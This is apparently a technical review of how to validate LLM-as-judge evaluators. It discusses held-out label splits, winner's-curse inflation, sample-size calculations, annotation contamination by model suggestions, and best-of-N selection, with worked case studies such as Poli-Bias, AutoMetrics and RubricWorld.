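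A judge that agrees well with held-out labels may therefore still be unsafe for comparing groups. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated significance tests on raw judge scores and found that, for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant. In one demonstration, the researchers combined several judges, kept a held-out validation set and had two people label a random subset. The combined judge reached "substantial agreement" but still produced a highly significant false result.

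Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses the human labels to correct the result instead of only to approve the judge. The simplest form takes the judge's average score over all outputs and adds the average difference (human minus judge) on the labelled ones. Doing this separately for each group removes bias that differs between groups. The labelled outputs must be a random sample or be weighted to account for how they were chosen. They should also play no part in tuning, because a judge tuned on them will seem less biased than it is.

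### Poli-Bias and labels that started as a judge's scores

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, were stricter about when they could look at their held-out labels. In their benchmark, a language model analyses two versions of an invented violation of international law, with the aggressor and the victim swapped. Claude Opus 4.5, the judge, then rates how unevenly the two answers treat the countries, from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions such as loaded wording and assignment of blame.

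The team had labels for 199 pairs of answers. It used 20 pairs for calibration, allowed at most two rounds of changes to the prompt, and set the criterion for accepting the second round before anyone saw the results. Because the team withheld the other 179 pairs until the prompt was final and then scored them once, selection on these pairs cannot have inflated the judge's weighted kappa, which was 0.74 (95% interval 0.68 to 0.78).

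The problem is the human labels, about four in five of which are scores that Claude gave first. In an earlier study, 20 annotators each reviewed ten pairs alongside the scores of an earlier version of the judge, which was the same Claude model with a different prompt. They marked whether they agreed, disagreed or were unsure about each score. They agreed with 80.6% of the 1,000 scores, and each score they agreed with became the label. Whenever the new version of the judge repeats one of these scores, this counts as agreement with a human.

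Experiments suggest that annotators who see a model's suggestions often give labels they would not have given unprompted. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, with or without suggestions from a language model. People who saw suggestions tended to adopt them, which significantly changed the mix of labels. Language models also scored significantly higher when evaluated on the assisted labels. Expertise may not prevent this. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' labels matched the model's 43.9% of the time without suggestions and 71.5% of the time with them.

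A locked test set does not protect against this kind of inflation, because the earlier judge influenced the labels on both sides of the split. Abboud and colleagues point this out and report agreement separately for the 132 held-out labels that annotators had corrected. Claude's kappa on those was only 0.33, which is too pessimistic because they are all cases that an earlier version of the same judge got wrong. The comparison with a second judge, GLM-4.7, is more informative. Claude's kappa was higher than GLM-4.7's on all the labels (0.74 vs. 0.64) but lower on the corrected ones (0.33 vs. 0.38). One would expect this if Claude's lead came partly from its similarity to the earlier version, although a difference of 0.05 on 132 labels could easily be chance.

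For validation, the team had two annotators score 50 new pairs in a separate study, without seeing any judge's scores. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.75, while Claude's kappa with them was 0.50. Half of the pairs were those on which the two judges disagreed most. On the other 25, which were drawn at random, Claude's kappa with the annotators was 0.69, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.81.

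The comparison is therefore between 0.74 and 0.69, which suggests only slight inflation. But the 95% interval for 0.69 runs from 0.34 to 0.81, so the inflation could be large or absent. The two samples also contain different answers. A more direct test would have new annotators label some of the 179 locked pairs blind, then compare the judge's agreement with the new and existing labels on those pairs.

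### Five half-point steps in a drug-discovery judge

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* uses a much smaller test set, of ten questions. Its judge, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, grades the answers of ChatInvent, an assistant used at AstraZeneca, on completeness, relevancy, structural clarity and scope adherence. The judge is meant to match the majority vote of five experts. The developers tuned it by adding examples from 20 labelled questions to its prompt, and alignment on the test questions rose from 0.800 to 0.862.

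Alignment is the average credit per verdict. A verdict earns 1 if it matches the experts', 0.5 if it is one step away and 0 if it is two steps away. Ten questions with four dimensions each make 40 verdicts, so the total credit rose from 32 to 34.5. If every change was a single step, the gain of 2.5 is a net improvement of five verdicts out of 40. If the judge also corrected some two-step errors, as few as three verdicts could account for the gain.

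Suppose five verdicts improved and none got worse. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a result at least that one-sided would happen by chance one time in 16. Six improvements and one deterioration give the same net gain, but the chance rises to one in eight. These figures are too favorable, because the four verdicts on a question all concern the same answer and may change together.

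The starting score of 0.800 is also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. On all 30 questions, the untuned judge differed from the experts on 16 of 120 verdicts, always by one step, which would give an alignment of about 0.93. For the score on the ten test questions to be 0.800, nearly all of those 16 disagreements would have to be on those ten. It seems more likely that the developers measured the two results differently, perhaps using a majority over three runs for one and a single run for the other.

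The developers had also compared four models on all 30 questions before choosing Gemini, so the ten test questions had some influence on the judge. This could raise both the starting and final scores but should have little effect on the difference between them. The fall in completeness disagreements from seven to five, mentioned earlier, matches a calculation over all 30 questions, so it seems to include the 20 that supplied the examples.

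The examples may well have helped, since worked examples often do. Selection bias is probably small, because the developers report only one tuned version. The main weakness is that ten questions are too few to tell whether an improvement of this size is real.

### Explore, Select, Evaluate

The three-way split of labels that Fang and colleagues propose belongs to a procedure they call Explore, Select, Evaluate. With 300 labelled items, it could go like this:

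1. Before writing any prompts, decide how much agreement the task requires. In the guide's example, expert annotators agreed with each other at a level above 0.85, so the authors expected about the same from the model. A target set in advance also tells the developers when to stop revising.
2. **Explore** with 45 items. Read the errors, rewrite the instructions and try again as often as necessary. Any labelled examples that go into the prompt must come from these items.
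3. Freeze a list of promising prompts.
4. **Select** with 165 items. Score every prompt on the list on the same items and keep the best. Make no further changes to the prompts after seeing these scores.
5. **Evaluate** with the last 90 items. Fix the prompt and the model settings, score the judge, and report the result. If its verdicts vary between runs, run it several times and average the agreement.

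None of the three projects followed this procedure exactly. The Charles University team used its 540 labels for both exploring and selecting, and chose Kimi as its main judge after seeing the results on the 108 held-out texts. That makes little difference here, because the team chose Kimi for its cost and Kimi did not have the highest kappa. Abboud and colleagues came closest, but they had to use the same 20 pairs to revise the prompt and to choose between versions. To follow the procedure, the drug-discovery team would have needed to choose its model without using the ten test questions.

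If the developers revise the prompt again after a disappointing final score, they need new labels for the next test, and the procedure does not specify where to get them. A software agent that can request the score repeatedly may use up a held-out set within a single search.

### How many held-out labels it takes to resolve five points

The 90 items in the example would give a rather imprecise answer. At a true accuracy of 0.80, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points in either direction. To reduce the margin to 5 points, the developers would need

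$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.80 \times 0.20}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

labels. Under the 20–30% share that Fang and colleagues recommend for the Evaluate stage, this means labelling between about 820 and 1,230 items in total.

Comparing two judges is a different problem. Suppose one is truly 5 points more accurate than the other, and the developers want an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level. If both judges score the same items, and exactly one of them is right on a share $d$ of those items, the developers need about

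$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{d - 0.05^2}{0.05^2}$$

labels, where 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. Similar judges have a small $d$ and need fewer labels.

| Purpose | Held-out labels needed |
|---|---|
| One judge, true accuracy 90%, margin of 5 points | 138 |
| One judge, true accuracy 80%, margin of 5 points | 246 |
| Two judges on the same items, $d$ = 10% | 306 |
| Two judges on the same items, $d$ = 15% | 463 |
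| Two judges on the same items, $d$ = 20% | 620 |
| Two judges on different items, accuracies 80% and 85% | about 900 for each |

Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. That is about right when both versions score the same items, but somewhat too low if the versions differ a lot.

Detecting a 5-point drop between a judge's development and held-out scores takes far more labels, because the two scores come from different items. With 540 development labels, developers would need nearly 2,000 held-out labels for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 85% to 80%. With 108 held-out labels, they could reliably detect only a drop of about 12 points. A small held-out set can therefore catch a badly overfitted judge, but finding no significant drop is weak evidence that the judge has not overfitted.

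Estimating kappa takes even more labels because its errors are larger. A margin of 0.05 takes about 980 labels in the balanced example given at the beginning and about 2,400 in the skewed one.

These figures also assume that every label is independent. The 179 locked pairs in Poli-Bias have nearly 900 labels, but the five labels on each pair concern the same two answers. If labels on the same pair had a correlation of 0.3, 900 of them would give about as much information as 400 independent ones. When experts' time is limited, labelling one dimension on many items usually measures a judge's accuracy on that dimension more precisely than labelling every dimension on a few.

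Few teams can afford hundreds of expert labels for every judge. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, but 15 is only the minimum the methods need to work. With 15 labels and a judge whose true accuracy is 0.80, the margin of error is still about 20 percentage points.

Teams that mainly want to measure the quality of the graded outputs, rather than the judge's accuracy, can use fewer human labels. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes that the judge rate every output and people rate only a subsample, with more human ratings for the kinds of output where the judge predicts those ratings poorly. The statistical power the study needs then determines the number of human ratings. The reduction depends on how well the judge's scores correlate with the human ones. At a squared correlation of 0.4, which Arawjo gives as the minimum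 for the method to be worthwhile, a large number of judge scores can replace about 40% of the human labels. These methods do not reduce the number of labels needed to measure the judge's own accuracy.

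## A rubric tuned on eight papers and a search over 4,480 judges

A large search does not necessarily inflate its winner's score more than a small one. One project tried seven rewrites of a grading instruction and checked them on five papers. Another compared 4,480 LLM judges and made its final choice using 3,548 human-labelled comparisons. The larger search probably inflated its winner's score only a little, but the inflation in the smaller one is harder to assess.

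### A rubric that prefers human writing

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) wanted an evaluator that could train language models to write better. In their main task, a model writes a missing section of a computer science paper, such as the abstract or the conclusion, at about the length of the original. Ordinary LLM judges were unsuitable for this. In direct comparisons, they preferred the model's section to the human one 64 to 85% of the time. With rubrics that a language model had written for each paper, the model's section scored higher every time.

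Li and colleagues therefore tuned the meta-prompt, the instruction that tells a language model how to write a rubric for a given paper. Each rubric has four to six weighted criteria. A judge model scores a section from 0 to 10 on each, and the software averages the scores and penalises sections of the wrong length. Li and colleagues assumed that the human-written section was better, without having anyone rate the sections, and searched for the largest gap between its score and the model-written section's.

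The data came from the 13 papers, out of 400, that the language model Muse Spark 1.1 had rated highest for writing quality. Eight papers, with 32 sections, were for training, and five, with 20 sections, were for validation. Muse Spark also generated the rubrics, wrote the competing sections and judged the results. In each iteration, another model, Kimi K2.6, rewrote the guidance after receiving the current version, the average gap on the training papers and a summary of the training examples, starting with the worst. It received nothing from the validation papers.

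Over seven iterations, the validation gap rose from −4.2 to +2.76. It became positive at iteration 4, peaked at iteration 5, and roughly followed the training gap. Li and colleagues interpret the two curves as evidence of generalisation to held-out papers without overfitting.

### What the parallel curves support

Most of that interpretation holds up. If the average gap varied between papers with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the mean over five papers would have a standard error of about 0.7. The seven-point rise would be ten times that, which luck in choosing among seven versions cannot produce. The guidance also contains nothing specific to the training papers. Under it, the rubric writer should penalise sections that try to summarise the whole paper, but should not penalise an author for leaving out details that belong elsewhere. Li and colleagues repeated the search three times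 with each of three optimiser models, and two of the three, Kimi and Opus 5, found a positive gap.

The size of the final gap is less certain. Li and colleagues keep the best version from all the iterations and identify iteration 5 as the peak by its validation gap. If they also used that gap to choose which version to keep, the five papers became part of the development set, and +2.76 is the highest of several noisy scores. If iterations 4 to 7 were equally good, the expected-maximum calculation with a standard error of 0.7 gives an inflation of about 0.7 points for independent errors and 0.4 for errors with a correlation of 0.6. The published averages suggest a similar figure. Over the search, the validation score rose to 5.0 for the human sections and fell to 2.7 for the model's. If those are the values at the last iteration, the gap there was 2.3, about half a point below the peak.

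Half a point is too small to overturn the conclusion that the tuned rubrics favor the human sections, but it weakens the argument from the parallel curves. Choosing an iteration for its validation gap raises the validation curve at the point where a reader compares it with the training curve, which could hide a modest amount of overfitting. For another meta-prompt, which Opus 5 tuned with GPT-5.6 as the judge, the gap was 1.69 on the training papers and 1.79 on the validation papers. This is good evidence against memorisation of the training papers, but selection on the validation papers would also raise the validation gap relative to the training gap, as would five validation papers that happened to be easy.

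Li and colleagues could have avoided the problem simply by choosing the iteration with the largest training gap, because its validation gap would then have been an unselected estimate. They could also have scored the finished meta-prompt on some of the 90 papers they had set aside to check the trained writers. A smaller gap there would be hard to interpret, though, because those papers are probably not as well written as the 13. In their comparison with GPT-5.6's writing, the gap was 1.39 for the best-written papers and 0.37 for the worst. They did set aside 60 test examples for each of two other tasks, continuing stories and writing Wikipedia sections, and the human originals outscored every model on both.

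### Other judges and other writers

Testing on held-out papers can show only that the rubrics work on new papers. The meta-prompt might still depend on the judge or the writer used in the search.

The gap was 2.76 with Muse Spark as the judge, but fell to 1.65 with GPT-5.6, 1.95 with Qwen3.8 and 2.15 with Qwen3.5-27B. Selection may explain some of the drop, since the search chose the version that did best with Muse Spark. But judges also differ in how widely they spread their scores. A meta-prompt for stories, also tuned with Muse Spark, had a gap of 2.77 with that judge and 4.52 with GPT-5.6. With the small Qwen3.5-27B, the gap was −0.80, meaning the same rubrics scored the model's writing higher than the prize-winning novelists'.

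The dependence on the writer is more worrying. Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model to score well on the first set of tuned rubrics, then repeated the search to find weaknesses in the trained model. On a scale where the human original gets 10, the trained model scored only 7.0 on the second set of rubrics. But with GPT-5.6 as the judge, seven of the nine models without this training scored above 10 on the same rubrics, including Muse Spark at 11.4. A rubric can therefore separate human writing from one model's writing and still rank most other models above the human. This problem only shows up when the rubric is tested on held-out writers, however many held-out papers are used.

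### 4,480 judges in three rounds

*Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) describes a much larger search, over 4,480 judge configurations that differ in the language model, the prompt and other settings. Each judge picks the better of two answers. The aim of the search is to find judges that agree with people and are cheap to run.

Scoring every judge on all the labels would have been expensive, so the search filtered the judges in three rounds. The first round scored all of them on a few comparisons and dropped the least promising. The rest went on to a round with more comparisons. The last two columns of the table are calculations in percentage points. Both assume agreement near 50%, and the final column also assumes that all the judges in a round are equally good and have independent errors.

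| Round | Judges | Human-labelled comparisons | Standard error for one judge | Inflation of the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,480 | 400 | 2.5 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 400 | 3,548 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

The three rounds require at most 4.7 million verdicts, compared with 15.9 million for scoring every judge on all 3,548 comparisons. Fewer verdicts are enough because the first round only has to identify judges that are clearly worse. A judge truly five points above the cut-off would score below it about 2% of the time, and a judge one point above would do so about a third of the time. The procedure will therefore reliably find a good judge, but not necessarily the best one.

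The top score after round 1 would be a very poor estimate of the winner's quality, but the final score depends on nearly nine times as many comparisons. If the last round includes comparisons from earlier rounds, the survivors' final scores still reflect some of the luck that helped them advance. Even then, the average inflation cannot exceed the largest error among all 4,480 judges on the 3,548 comparisons, which is about 3.1 points under the same assumptions. If the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the limit would be 1.9 points.

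Salinas and colleagues also found that the underlying models differ in quality, which reduces the inflation further. Suppose the true agreement rates have a standard deviation of 3 points across all 4,480 judges and 2 points across the 400 finalists. By Hu and Tang's formula, choosing the winner after round 1 would overstate its agreement by about 5.8 points, compared with about 1 point after round 3. Most of the difference comes from the extra labels.

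Salinas and colleagues chose three judges on the validation comparisons and then tested them on 3,000 comparisons that the search had not used. The judges' agreement with people was 0.45, 0.47 and 0.49, each with a margin of about 0.01. People could also declare a tie, so random guessing among the three verdicts would be right a third of the time. These test results are the figures to rely on. The validation results appear in plots, but comparing them with the test results would reveal little. The difference between a score on 3,548 comparisons and one on 3,000 has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, so an inflation of one point could not be distinguished from noise.

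### Regression on fewer than 80 labels

A search can also combine candidates instead of choosing one. *AUTOMETRICS* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds an evaluator from many weaker ones. A language model writes 17 metrics for a task, most of them LLM judges that each check one criterion or follow one rubric. The system adds these to a bank of 48 published metrics and uses written descriptions to pick the 30 most relevant. It then runs these 30 on the training items and fits a regression to the human labels.

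The method is partial least squares. Let $X$ hold the metrics' scores, each rescaled to the same mean and spread, and let $y$ hold the human labels. The regression finds the weights $w$, with a total length of 1, that maximise

$$\mathrm{cov}(Xw, y)^2$$

The solution gives each metric a weight proportional to its covariance with the labels. Because the metrics are on the same scale, ranking them by weight also ranks them by their correlation with the labels in the sample. AutoMetrics keeps the five with the largest weights and refits the regression. So this step, too, selects the best-scoring candidates on a small development set.

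With $n$ labels, the measured correlation of a useless metric has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Among 30 useless and independent metrics, the strongest correlation in either direction would average about 0.5 with 20 labels, 0.26 with 80 and 0.09 with 640. On test items, the finished evaluators reached a Kendall's tau (a correlation between rankings) of 0.145 to 0.382, which corresponds to ordinary correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.6. With 20 labels, a useless metric can therefore look as good as the best finished evaluators by chance.

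This fits what Ryan and colleagues found when they varied the number of training labels from 5 to 640. Performance levelled off at about 80 labels on all three datasets. With fewer, results varied widely from run to run, and on one dataset adding the published metrics made the evaluator worse. They now leave out the published metrics by default when a user has fewer than 80 labels, which leaves a smaller set of candidates, all written for the task.

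They chose the system's settings on development sets and reported the main results on test sets. The table gives Kendall's tau for the runs with Qwen3-32B.

| Dataset | Items in total | Development set, all metrics | Development set, generated metrics only | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpEval | 360 | 0.275 | 0.276 | 0.316 |
| HelpSteer2 | 20,324 | 0.387 | 0.308 | 0.342 |
| EvalGen | 100 | 0.474 | 0.503 | 0.382 |
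| RealHumanEval | 5,204 | 0.152 | 0.132 | 0.145 |
| CoGym | 72 | 0.329 | 0.433 | 0.365 |

There is no consistent drop from development to test. One reason may be that Ryan and colleagues chose a single group of settings for all tasks, which left little room to fit any one development set. But the results for the two smallest datasets are very uncertain. CoGym, a set of travel plans, has 37 training items, so at most 35 remain for development and testing together. The standard error of Kendall's tau on 35 items is about 0.12. The published interval of ±0.08 for the test result covers variation between five runs, but not variation due to which plans were in the test set. With GPT-4o-mini instead of Qwen3-32B, the test result on CoGym was −0.034.

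Extra rows of data do not always help. For an airline customer-service task, Ryan and colleagues ran an agent eight times on each of 25 training examples, which gave 200 scored conversations. Because these conversations cover only 25 problems, they are closer to 25 labels than to 200 for the regression. The software removed two of the five selected metrics because their weights were negative. Ryan and colleagues suspect that metrics trained on so few examples begin to learn features of those particular examples.

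### Confidence bounds on every rubric edit

AutoMetrics relies on having enough labels. *RUBRICWORLD* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead requires each change to a rubric to pass a statistical test on new labels. Its evaluator is a language model that grades students' and teachers' written answers, and the search edits the rubric one rule at a time. The paper treats each score as a series of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an essay deserves at least a 4. An edit's correction rate is the share of wrong decisions it corrects, and its degradation rate is the share of right decisions it makes wrong. If an edit corrects 6 of 20 wrong decisions and makes 2 of 80 right ones wrong, the rates are 30% and 2.5%.

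In each round, the search proposes five edits, and a small predictive model trained on the results of earlier edits picks one. The software then grades a set of answers the search has never used, with and without the edit. It accepts the edit only if the lower confidence bound on the correction rate is at least 80% and the upper bound on the degradation rate is at most 8% at every protected score boundary.

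These bounds require a fair number of answers even when nothing goes wrong. If an edit spoils none of $n$ right decisions, the upper bound on its degradation rate is

$$1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the error probability allowed for that bound. Suppose there are three boundaries to protect and a 5% error probability for the whole edit. That makes four bounds, one for correction and three for degradation, with $\alpha = 0.0125$ each. The software then needs at least 53 right decisions at each boundary, none of them spoiled, and 20 wrong decisions, all corrected. At the boundary that the edit targets, no answer can count toward both, so each round needs at least 73 new answers.

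On ASAP2.0, a large set of student essays, the search raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on 2,596 test essays from 18.2% to 46.7%. The strict test seems to have preserved earlier progress with little loss in weighted kappa. Measured degradation was 3.2% with the strict test and 7.8% with a rule that used only observed rates. Weighted kappa was 0.451 with the strict test and 0.460 with the other rule, a difference smaller than the typical variation between runs.

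It is unclear how often edits passed the test. In the ASAP2.0 experiments with GPT-5 mini, the selected edits corrected 16.2% of their target errors on average, so at most about one in five can have corrected 80% or more. Since the original rubric was so poor, one or two very large corrections might explain its improvement, but checking this would require the number of accepted edits.

The results on EIR, a private set of short answers, raise a similar question. Its five questions have between 199 and 434 answers each. Excluding the test answers and the 150 per question used to train and tune the predictive model, at most 240 remain for any question, or 48 per round over five rounds. Even with only one boundary to protect, the statistical test needs 62 answers at the 5% level. Yet accuracy with GPT-5 mini rose from 73.4% to 81.2%. Either Pu and colleagues pooled answers across questions,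 or they allowed a higher error probability, or some of the edits lacked the evidence the method requires.

### Reusing the certification answers

Each bound covers one edit, so five edits with a 5% error probability each have a combined error probability of up to 25%, even if every round uses new answers. Keeping the combined probability to 5% over five rounds with three protected boundaries raises the minimum from 73 to 99 answers per round, or 495 in total.

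A long search quickly runs out of new answers. Pu and colleagues set aside 1,500 ASAP2.0 essays for these tests, which allows 300 per round over five rounds or 75 per round over 20. They also ran a 100-round search, for which 1,500 essays would allow only 15 per round, too few to accept any edit. Pu and colleagues say that when a run lacks new answers for each round, its results are only empirical observations and carry no guarantee.

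If every round reuses the same answers, the bound still holds for the first edit. But the next proposal depends on whether that edit passed, so it is no longer independent of the answers used to test it. The stated 5% guarantee then doesn't cover later edits, although the errors won't necessarily be toward accepting too many. The lock-in that Hu and Tang describe can also make a good edit fail, because the current rubric may have judged some of these answers correctly by luck.

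The loss of protection depends on what the search learns from each test. Suppose it learns only whether the edit passed, and everything else it uses comes from other answers. Then there is one possible edit in the first round, two in the second, depending on the first result, and four in the third, for a total of 31 over five rounds. A guarantee that covers all 31 also covers the ones the search tries. With four bounds per edit, $\alpha$ becomes $0.05/124$, or about 0.0004, and the minimum is 94 right decisions and 36 wrong ones. So 130 reused answers could support the same joint guarantee as 495 new ones. Over 100 rounds, the minimum would be 1,215 answers, within the 1,500 essays available.

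These minimums assume perfect results, and real edits would need more answers. The calculation also fails if the search receives more than a pass or fail result, such as the measured rates or the answers the grader got wrong.

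## When a tuned judge is used to pick the best answer

A tuned judge is often used for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several answers to the same prompt, the judge scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This adds a second selection bias to the one from choosing the judge. Developers who pick a judge on a small set of labels tend to get one whose mistakes happen to fall outside that set, and the answer that judge scores highest tends to be one it overrates. Testing the judge on held-out labels corrects only the first bias.

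Developers can sometimes skip the first selection. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) uses the labels to calibrate the combined votes of all the judges instead of keeping only the most accurate. Using every judge beat keeping the top few in nearly every comparison. With 38 judges on one benchmark, the log loss (a measure of error in predicted probabilities) was 0.0157, compared with 0.0185 for the best judge from each of nine model families. The combination still depends on the labels, so its reported accuracy needs a held-out test too.

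### Overall and within-prompt correlation

Landesberg (2026) studied the second selection in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous language models. Each prompt had four answers of broadly similar quality, all from Llama models. The judge scored every answer from 0 to 100, and its scores correlated at 0.47 with a set of reference scores. Many teams would consider such a judge good enough to choose answers.

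Landesberg measured its usefulness by recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{q_{\text{judge}} - q_{\text{random}}}{q_{\text{best}} - q_{\text{random}}}$$

Here each $q$ is the average reference score of the answers chosen by the judge, at random, or with perfect knowledge. Recovery was only 21.0%, with a 95% interval from 18.9% to 23.3%. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

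The correlation was misleading because most of the variation in scores was between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. These differences made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in the judge's. A judge can reach a respectable correlation by recognising which prompts are hard, but this doesn't help it choose the best answer, because all four answers are to the same prompt.

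To get the within-prompt correlation, subtract each prompt's average from the scores of its answers, then correlate what is left. In Landesberg's data, it was 0.27. The overall correlation combines it with the correlation between prompt averages, which works out at about 0.53:

$$0.53\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81} + 0.27\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} \approx 0.41 + 0.06 = 0.47$$

Only 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47 comes from telling answers to the same prompt apart. A judge that couldn't do this at all would still have an overall correlation of 0.41, and one with a perfect within-prompt correlation would reach 0.63. Measuring the overall correlation on thousands of labels not used in tuning would remove any selection bias, but the result would still be weak evidence of whether the judge can choose the best answer to a prompt.

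The within-prompt correlation, $\rho$, is a better guide. It equals the expected recovery if scores follow a bell curve and never tie. The highest of four judge scores is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the prompt's mean. The answer with that score is on average $1.03\rho$ standard deviations better than the mean, while the truly best answer is on average 1.03 better. The expected recovery is the ratio of the two, $\rho$, which is 27% here and not far above the actual 21%.

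### Ties and the pool of answers

Landesberg attributes the remaining gap partly to ties. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time, and for 99% of prompts at least two answers shared the top score. If four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 all get the same score, the choice among them is random, and the chosen answer is worth 0.74 on average.

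Asking the judge to compare answers directly removes most ties. On 7,000 pairs, the tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which raise both recovery figures. But in a small test where the judge compared all four answers with one another, recovery was lower than with ordinary scores, falling from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40. A team would have to try both methods on its own task.

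Rescaling the scores does not help. Across five judges, a calibration that preserved the order of the scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because picking the highest score depends only on the order.

Recovery also depends on which answers are in the pool. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the four similar answers. The number of answers also matters. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking a verified answer from a group with four to seven flawed ones than from a pair with one. Some of that drop follows from having more rivals. If the right answer wins each comparison 90% of the time, and the comparisons are independent, it beats five rivals only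 59% of the time. A held-out test should therefore match the judge's intended use in both the number of answers per prompt and the models that produce them.

The five judges that Landesberg compared on 500 prompts differed widely:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
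| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation ranks these judges in exactly the same order as recovery does. A team that used it to choose among them would have chosen well, and would have been wrong only if it took a correlation of 0.47 to mean that the judge would be useful.

The headline figure of 21% may describe a different judge from the one Landesberg names. Landesberg names GPT-5 and takes the reference scores from an earlier project without saying what produced them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) seems to describe that project, since it uses the same five kinds of answers to Chatbot Arena prompts. There, GPT-5 supplied the reference scores, and the judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model. In a separate test, GPT-4.1-nano had correlations of 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, very close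 to the headline judge's, whereas GPT-5 reached the 79.8% recovery mentioned above. The 21% may therefore show how well a small model imitates a large one, rather than how well a leading model predicts human preferences. The arithmetic of the two correlations is the same either way.

Using a judge to pick answers could give worse results than using no judge. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) reports a test in which the developers settled their selection rules on 120 questions and then scored 30 new ones once. Choosing among four answers to each new question, the judge picked a correct answer for 3 of the 30. Always taking the first answer was correct for 4, and a majority vote for 6. Scoring new questions only once avoids selection bias, but differences of one and three questions are too small to show that the judge did harm.

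### Scoring the winner a second time

Many judges give the same answer different scores on different runs, so the winner's curse affects the choice of answer as well as the choice of judge. If every answer to a prompt deserves 6 out of 10 and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the average top score is about 7.0 for 4 answers and 7.8 for 16, based on the constants from Hu and Tang.

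*Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) analyses two remedies. The simpler one is to rescore the chosen answer with the same judge and report only the new score. Because this score played no part in the choice, its error averages zero. This remedy requires one extra judgement per prompt.

The other remedy works with scores that the team has already collected. Suppose the judge has scored three answers three times each:

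| Answer | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7.0 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6.7 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 |

The usual report would be that the best answer scores 7.0. The holdout method instead chooses with two columns and evaluates with the third, in every possible way:

1. On scores 1 and 2, A wins with an average of 7.0, and its third score is 7.
2. On scores 2 and 3, B wins with an average of 7.5, and its first score is 5.
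3. On scores 1 and 3, A wins with an average of 7.5, and its second score is 6.

The estimate is the average of 7, 5 and 6, which is 6.0. The estimate from one prompt is rough, so a team would average the estimates over many prompts.

This estimate applies to a system that chooses with two scores per answer, not three. Shah and Li prove that this limitation is unavoidable. If a table holds $K$ scores per answer and the system chooses with $J$, an unbiased estimate that works for every kind of independent scoring error exists only when $J < K$.

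The simplest case shows why. Take two answers that the judge passes with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The system asks for one verdict on each, picks the answer that passes, and tosses a coin if the verdicts match. The chosen answer's pass rate is then on average

$$\frac{p+q}{2} + \frac{(p-q)^2}{2}$$

which contains $p^2$. A single verdict $x$ is either 0 or 1, so its square is just $x$ again, and no formula that uses one verdict per answer can average $p^2$. With two verdicts on the same answer, the product averages exactly $p^2$. Choosing with one verdict therefore takes a table with two, and the same argument extends to larger numbers. A fresh score for the winner gets around the limit because it is not part of the fixed table. In the example above, the team could keep choosing with all three scores and have the judge score A a fourth time.

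For a single prompt, a biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. In one of Shah and Li's simulations, the judge scored eight equally good answers 16 times each, and single scores had a standard deviation of 1. The mean squared error was 0.18 for the holdout method and 0.15 for reporting the highest average. But the highest average is about 0.36 too high, and averaging over more prompts does not reduce this bias. The holdout estimate is unbiased, so over 100 prompts it would typically be off by about 0.04.

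### What a fresh judgement cannot remove

The holdout method assumes that errors in repeated scores of the same answer are independent, but they may not be if, for example, all the scores come from one session. Shah and Li simulated this with quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.4. The estimate was too high by 0.04 when the errors had a correlation of 0.1, by 0.14 at 0.4, and by 0.24 at 0.8. All their experiments used artificial scores, so it is unclear how far real judges depart from the assumption.

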